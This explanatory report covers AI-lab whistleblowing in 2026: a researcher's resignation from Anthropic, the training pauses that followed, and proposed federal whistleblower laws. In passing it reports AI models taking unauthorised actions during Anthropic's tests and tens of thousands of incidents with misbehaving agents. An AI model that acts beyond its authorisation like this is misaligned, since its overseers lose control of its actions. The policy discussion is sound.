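In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months there and a longer period at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

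Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two researchers still working at Anthropic publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Their statements are probably the best evidence that some of the open criticism the 2024 signers wanted now exists, at least at Anthropic.

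Neither company answered reporters immediately. By 11 September Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with his staff and hoped that rivals would join, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Within days of the resignation Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had all said development needed to slow down. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*.

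Coxon does not consider himself a whistleblower, because he revealed no company secrets. He told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors but feared it would have to in future, so regulators had no incident to investigate. His warning was not obviously new either. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, has written on X that "we may not survive this", but Coxon became the public face of the issue. The summer's security breaches had made people more receptive to such warnings, but Coxon's resignation seems to have drawn more attention than Benton's partly by luck.

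On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering several AI bills. One would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay, much as the SEC does with the fines it collects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives only after the council speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Musk's AI company stayed away despite a subpoena. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reported that the others testified under oath.

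Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the figure was 1% or 20% because neither was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". Coxon told the council that its idea of a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help in the short term but that development itself had to slow, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. His resignation could not oblige the companies to answer anyone. The council's subpoena power got them to attend, but it couldn't make their answers informative.

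### What slowed the companies down

The companies did slow some of their work in the second half of 2026, in several steps:

- **Late July.** Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training.
- **18 August.** OpenAI announced a wider slowdown, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It included a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it was preparing to release, and its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold.
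- **August.** Anthropic paused some cyber tests and high-risk training environments after its own models took unauthorised actions, then resumed most of the training.
- **Late September.** OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had added safeguards, according to an Axios story that the news agency Report (2026) summarised.
- **30 November.** Anthropic said it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

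Nolan writes that the summer pauses were partly a response to the July petition. But EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI cited other reasons for its August slowdown, namely the breach and early signs that its coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Altman had described a pause by 30 July, two days after the petition came out. The breach therefore looks like the main cause, and the petition may have made the slowdown easier to justify to staff and investors.

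Politicians were making similar demands. OpenAI announced the August slowdown a week after Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of the leading companies to stop development. Casar (2026) complained to Amodei on 2 September that Anthropic had failed to release the logs he wanted from its own security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic also had commercial motives. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public, and heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI short of computing power. A pause in training could have eased the shortage.

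Coxon's influence is clearest in the executives' statements of early September, because they came so soon afterwards. But Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause AI, and Altman had said in July that the pace might have to slow, so Coxon may have changed how forcefully they spoke more than what they thought. The companies' actions also did not always match their statements. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, ten days after announcing its slowdown, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

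OpenAI's September pause again had a more immediate explanation than Coxon. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) noted that reports of misbehaving agents were mounting. The report's summary adds that both companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents with outside safety researchers.

Public pressure may have played a larger part in Anthropic's November delay, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Public Citizen, a consumer group, had responded to Coxon's resignation by condemning the companies' safety failures. On 12 November it and other nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI and three rivals to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). California sued OpenAI four days later. These suits came too late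 to explain any of OpenAI's pauses, but they preceded Anthropic's delay and could have influenced it.

The delay itself may matter little. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now runs, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. This is probably in part because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. Anthropic is also waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

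### Google and Project Maven in 2018

Google's staff had more success with a letter in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In a letter that The New York Times published that April, more than 3,000 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen people resigned. On 1 June, managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later, Pichai published principles that ruled out AI weapons.

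The Google employees won because they asked their own employer for a decision it could make by itself, on a contract that was due to end anyway. Google also needed engineers willing to do the work. Pacing the Frontier had none of these advantages, because it asked a government to organise cooperation between rival companies and countries.

The 2018 victory was limited. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, and in February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles. No contract or law had made the pledge binding. A year later, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter opposing the Pentagon's threats to force Anthropic to adapt its model to military needs. According to Lee (2026), 176 of Google's roughly 187,000 employees had signed by an early count.

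### The case for and against going public

The best reason to go public is that some concerns don't fit any other channel. Coxon complained that competition pushes every company to cut corners. Anthropic's internal channel handles breaches of its own scaling policy, and California's Attorney General handles breaches of law and specific dangers. Neither could do much about a complaint against the whole industry. Hitzig's objection to advertising was similar, though she could have raised it under OpenAI's internal policy, which covers any harm to customers.

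Publicity also works quickly. Altman was discussing a pause with his staff within days of Coxon's posts, when an employee who used the European directive could still have been waiting for an acknowledgement. A politician can dismiss one worried researcher as eccentric, but not more than a thousand. Having many signers also protects each of them, although people sign most freely when they least need protection, as at Anthropic in July, where the chief executive had signed too.

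However, a company with no duty to reply can choose which part of an appeal to answer. In its 2024 statement, OpenAI neither accepted nor rejected the four principles. In 2026, executives agreed with Coxon in general terms, which required nothing of them.

Public appeals also tend to include little evidence. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in The New York Times' article about the 2024 letter, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail, and they probably do, at least in part. But readers cannot tell whether a writer is withholding proof or has none. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives before the Hugging Face breach had a much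 more specific complaint than Coxon's, and the executives could reject it in private.

People who go public can lose money and have their motives questioned. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. Supporters of faster AI development have since accused him of taking part in a coordinated plot to win regulation that favours the biggest companies. He says he decided to leave on his own and sought advice from friends and AI safety advocates afterwards.

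The named signers of the 2024 letter have mostly done well. Nanda still works at Google DeepMind, and Saunders and Daniel Ziegler have joined Anthropic. But AI safety has its own nonprofits and sympathetic employers, which an accountant or warehouse worker who denounced an employer could not count on.

An earlier protest may have reduced the financial risk of Coxon's. He still holds equity in OpenAI, and before 2024 the company's exit papers would have put that equity at risk if he had criticised OpenAI in public.

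### Publicity alongside a formal report

Few people have gone public and filed a formal complaint at the same time, so any comparison of the two routes is rough. Frances Haugen did both, as did the OpenAI whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about the company's exit agreements. In both cases, the results visible to outsiders came from publicity. The formal complaints still mattered because they gave the whistleblowers legal protection and gave politicians a document to ask about.

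The two routes work best together when a rule connects them. Under the European directive, an authority that fails to act in time loses control over whether the matter becomes public, and Saunders's 30-day example would put a company in the same position. The threat of publicity then gives the recipient a reason to answer, but a person who has already published everything can no longer make that threat.

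The order also matters to someone like Mara, the tester in the invented example. If she signs an open letter about unmonitored models on 1 March and the company receives an anonymous report about one on 2 March, it will look first among the signers. Her employer could also say that it dismissed her over the letter, which SB 53 does not protect. (California separately bars employers from controlling their workers' political activities, which might cover a petition to the government but is less likely to cover an attack on one company.)

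An employee with a specific danger to report would do better to go to the Attorney General before signing an open letter, and to keep confidential details out of the letter. If the company then fired her and blamed the letter, she would have a dated, protected report to rely on.

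## Proposed federal protections and an AI whistleblower office

Going to the state's Attorney General before speaking out is sound advice in California, where SB 53 protects some reports of dangers that break no law. Most states and the federal government offer private-sector employees no similar protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792), which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, would provide it at the federal level.

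### What workers could report, and to whom

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It defines an employer as anyone in business who pays them for work, regardless of revenue or model size. In the invented example, Lena, the product engineer, and Owen, the contractor, would both gain protection they lack under SB 53.

They could report two things:

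- **An AI security vulnerability.** This is any lapse that could let somebody steal, or otherwise acquire, AI technology at or beyond the state of the art. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's weak defences against foreign spies would probably have qualified.
- **An AI violation.** This is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

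The worker needs only to reasonably believe that the conduct fits one of these descriptions, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. The worker can report to the US Attorney General, a regulator or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who seems to have the authority to deal with the problem. The bill doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside assessors such as METR.

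Suppose Mara, the tester, tells a senator on 2 March that her company's model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and the company fires her on 20 April. Her claim would go like this:

1. She complains to the Labor Department by 19 July. The bill borrows its complaint procedure from aviation law, which allows 90 days.
2. She and the company face the same burdens of proof as under SB 53.
3. If she files on 1 May and has no final decision by 28 October, 180 days later, she can sue in federal court and have a jury, provided she did not cause the delay in bad faith.
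4. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs.

The bill also sets time limits of three, six and ten years for lawsuits, but these would not help a whistleblower who missed the 90-day deadline for complaining to the department, because she must complain there before she can sue. No contract could waive any of these rights, and the company couldn't force her into private arbitration first.

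### Who would investigate the danger

That process only addresses what the company did to Mara. The bill doesn't require anyone to find out whether the model can help make a weapon. The senator and the Attorney General could both ignore her report, and neither has a deadline even to acknowledge it. A federal employee who reported the same danger to the Special Counsel would at least be owed a decision within 45 days. The bill mentions an "appropriate regulatory official" without naming one, and Congress has not given any agency the job of regulating AI models.

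Under the aviation law, when an airline worker complains of retaliation, the Labor Department must tell the Federal Aviation Administration, the safety regulator, what the worker alleged. The AI bill changes this step so that the department has to notify only the people named in the complaint, including the employer. A court might later examine the model to decide whether Mara's fears were reasonable, but she could not sue before late October, and the company in the example planned to release the model on 1 April.

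The bill makes the company's response matter in one place, the definition of an AI violation, and this may do more harm than good. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, call the words "failure to appropriately respond" unprecedented in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could use any response, however cosmetic, as a defence. For example, OpenAI's executives replied to the two employees who worried about monitoring, and the company's lawyers could call that a response.

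Gitau and colleagues may overstate the burden, since a reasonable belief is enough. But the phrase causes another problem. If Mara is the first to notice a danger, the company has not yet failed to respond to it, so her first email to her manager might not count as a protected report. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase, leaving the danger test from the federal employees' law, which courts have interpreted for three decades.

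### Contracts, outside testers and equity

Supporters of the bill have found other gaps. The ban on waiving rights helps a worker whom the company is already threatening, but it doesn't stop the company from asking people to sign a silencing agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a Government Accountability Office finding that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. It recommends a version of the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes the agreement itself a violation.

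Because the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, it also leaves out many outside testers. Transluce, for example, takes no payment from OpenAI. If one of its researchers warned a regulator about an OpenAI model and OpenAI cut off their access, the bill would give the researcher no claim against OpenAI. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone who has access to a system under a written agreement.

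Worries about the AI bill's definitions have good precedent. After Congress protected staff who reported fraud at listed companies in 2002, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress and the Supreme Court later widened the protection. The department would also handle complaints under the AI bill.

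The remedies may also fall short for people paid largely in equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, "double back pay" would come to roughly one year's total pay for each year lost. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might well count equity, but one sentence in the bill would remove the doubt. Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue and protection for foreign staff, who can lose their visas along with their jobs.

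Supporters of the bill have given conflicting advice on protecting public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting people who go public when other reporting has failed or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, who helped write that analysis, advised legislators against such a protection in their own guide, published the same month.

### Where the bill stands

None of these criticisms amounts to opposition. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, said on Lawfare's *A Right to Warn* that he could see no downside to the bill and that the most one could say against it was that it did not go far enough. Twenty-two groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill, in June 2025 to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

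The bill has not become law. The House version has eight sponsors from both parties, and BillTrack50, a service that follows legislation, lists no action on it since its introduction. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the Senate version by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and describes it as still pending in November. Under that procedure, one senator can block a bill by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reported that senators from both parties blocked a range of bills this way in the last week before the election break.

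Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes in some form. Lawmakers were still arguing over that bill at the start of December. If the final text leaves the amendment out, S. 1792 will expire with this Congress on 3 January 2027 and somebody will have to reintroduce it. Grassley will then be in the minority, because Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). S. 1792 has had Democratic sponsors from the start, so the change of control may not hurt it.

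### The Great American AI Act and California's law

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a second proposal as a draft for comment. The whistleblower section of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies most of S. 1792, including the recipients, the 180-day wait, the remedies and the ban on waivers. Like S. 1792, it doesn't require anyone to investigate the danger.

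The main difference is in what workers may report. The draft leaves out security vulnerabilities and limits an AI violation to breaches of federal law. But it protects any disclosure covered by the federal employees' whistleblower law, including its danger test. If courts accept that cross-reference, the draft would protect warnings about dangers that break no law, without the troublesome phrase about the company's response. It would also cover people who refuse an illegal order, as Gitau and colleagues want. A company could argue that the older law was written for government staff, so its engineers can't make such disclosures. The drafters could remove that doubt by writing the danger test into their definition.

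The draft would also stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a company does with a model before release, including deciding whether it is safe enough. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. It would affect California's protections unevenly:

- **Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code** would survive, because it applies to every employer, and the draft exempts laws of general applicability. Lawsuits for wrongful dismissal would survive too.
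- **SB 53's safety duties** would probably not. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) wrote that the draft could override state laws on frontier developers. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" those of California, New York and Illinois, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported.
- **SB 53's whistleblower chapter** could go either way. It governs how companies treat their staff, which isn't obviously model development, but it applies only to frontier developers and so is hardly a general law.

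If the chapter no longer applied, covered employees at the largest companies would lose their monthly updates, and directors would lose their quarterly reports. The draft's whistleblower section would protect more people than California's law does, but it has no replacement for the updates or the reports.

Obernolte and Trahan have since split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined floor vote in December. According to BillTrack50, the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, a narrower set of laws than the June wording covered. It would probably not override SB 53's ban on retaliation.

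The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to make rules and receive companies' incident reports, according to Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An employee who knew that a company had hidden an incident would then have an obvious official to tell.

### Thirty whistleblowers

Whether employees would use such an official depends on what makes people report. Beri and Baker studied this to help design an AI whistleblower office, a central body that would receive and investigate tips from the whole industry and offer rewards or protection. They examined 30 whistleblowing cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. The cases dated from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

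They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, mostly reading interviews and press reports, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reports and the motives. They recorded a field as unclear when the evidence was thin, so many of their results are ranges.

At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers had a moral motive, at least ten had a grudge, and money played a part in eight cases. Only four people used a procedure that could have paid them, so we can learn little from the money figure about what a reward scheme would do. The figure for moral motives also needs some caution. Beri and Baker compared several people's accounts to guard against self-flattery, but they classified the other four whistleblowers as unclear and none as lacking a moral motive, so their method may be unable to detect when one is absent.

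Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of those were later identified. Beri and Baker suspect that anonymous whistleblowers rarely become famous enough to appear on such lists, and that distress impairs people's judgement about protecting themselves. At least four of the 30 received death threats.

Their paper ends with ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty.
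2. Make penalties big enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law.
3. Ban retaliation, and ideally look for it without waiting for a complaint.
4. Offer witness protection to people facing threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips.
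8. Publicise it through press releases and compulsory training.
9. Build trust in it, for instance through endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider a service that advises people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

The recommendations are sensible, but the study supports some of them better than others. Its sample contains only people who reported and were noticed, so it can't show what would have persuaded silent witnesses to report. Beri and Baker acknowledge this, along with the small sample and the bias towards famous, mostly American cases. They recorded what they could about silent colleagues, but that information was too sparse to publish. The best support for paying rewards comes from experiments outside their data, in which payment made people more likely to report.

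### What the office would have to do

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggested that handling reports properly might matter more than protecting the people who make them. They proposed a secure government hotline or office with set procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on disclosures. Without one, they expected that nobody would know who was responsible for handling a warning, and that officials might never use it.

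Ganz and Koch's guide, published in July 2026 by their two organisations, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, is more exact. It covers seven areas of whistleblower law, from the dangers people may report to the notices employers must display. The last area is what a good law should require of the agency that receives reports:

- technical expertise in AI, on its own staff or readily available
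- systems that keep reports and identities confidential, and a way to report anonymously
- regular publication of how many cases it receives, how they end and how long they take
- independent fact-finders with clear deadlines, who hear from the whistleblower and report publicly
- an acknowledgement and substantive feedback within fixed periods, as under the European directive

S. 1792 imposes none of these requirements. The guide doesn't specify what happens if the agency misses a deadline. Ganz and Koch rule out the European remedy, which is to let the whistleblower go public. A less drastic option would be to copy the Special Counsel's procedure, in which Congress is notified when an agency fails to report.

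### Bad tips, secrets and expertise

An office that invites tips will receive many useless ones, especially if it pays. Beri and Baker answer that the number of false reports matters less than how often they succeed, because companies would gain little by obeying the law if innocent ones were regularly penalized. They are right about companies' incentives, but that doesn't solve the workload problem. They cite a critic's estimate that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people sorting its tips. At 25,000 tips a year, each person would have to handle two or three every working day. An AI office would cover a much smaller industry, but its tips would be harder to judge.

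Companies' worry about secrets is harder to answer under S. 1792 as it stands. The bill protects disclosures to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, whose offices vary in how well they could guard a model's design or instructions for making a weapon. It also protects only a "lawful act". The federal trade secret immunity doesn't cover disclosures about dangers that break no law, so Mara's employer could argue that revealing a secret to expose such a danger was itself unlawful. She might reply that the bill calls a poor response to danger a "violation", but a court would have to agree.

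Bullock and Arnold point out that a single office with secure systems would reassure companies more than 535 separate congressional offices would. But it would tempt thieves as much as any private store of whistleblowers' documents, so it should collect as little as it can from whistleblowers and, like the SEC, demand the rest from the company.

Lack of expertise may be the most serious practical obstacle. The government can't match the pay that Ganz and Koch report for engineers at Anthropic, and a badly staffed office could dismiss a real danger or overreact to a harmless one. But many concerns can be checked without a leading researcher. A competent engineer with access to the company's servers could find out in a few days whether Mara's company was monitoring its model. Judging whether a test result shows a real weapons risk is much harder, but the office could hire outside evaluators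 to do it.

### Would rewards distort people's motives?

Some critics fear that payment would "crowd out" conscience, so that people who would have reported out of duty weigh the personal gain instead. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence as conflicting and conclude that the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks. They also cite a study of 26 people who sued drug companies under a law that offered them 15% to 25% of the money recovered. These people said their main motives were still integrity, justice and altruism. Half reported stress-related health problems, so payment may be better understood as compensation for an ordeal.

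A reward could still encourage people to delay reporting, because their share of the penalty is worth more if the offence grows first. Delay is tolerable in a slow accounting fraud but much worse with a dangerous model. An office could reduce the share for people who delayed.

Beri and Baker suggest that, unless penalties are large enough to make up the difference, AI whistleblowers should get a larger share of them than the 10% to 30% the SEC pays, because they may be giving up exceptional careers. The payment must stay below the penalty, or a company and an employee could arrange an offence together and split the profit. They also warn that suddenly introducing a very generous scheme might make companies resist other rules, such as audits.

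Awards based on a percentage of penalties would be small under existing AI law. SB 53's largest penalty is $1 million, and 30% of that is about six months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer, by Ganz and Koch's figures. A danger that breaks no law carries no penalty, so reporting it would earn no award. Unless the office could also pay fixed sums for warnings that proved sound, someone like Mara would have to report for the moral reasons that Beri and Baker found in nearly all their cases.
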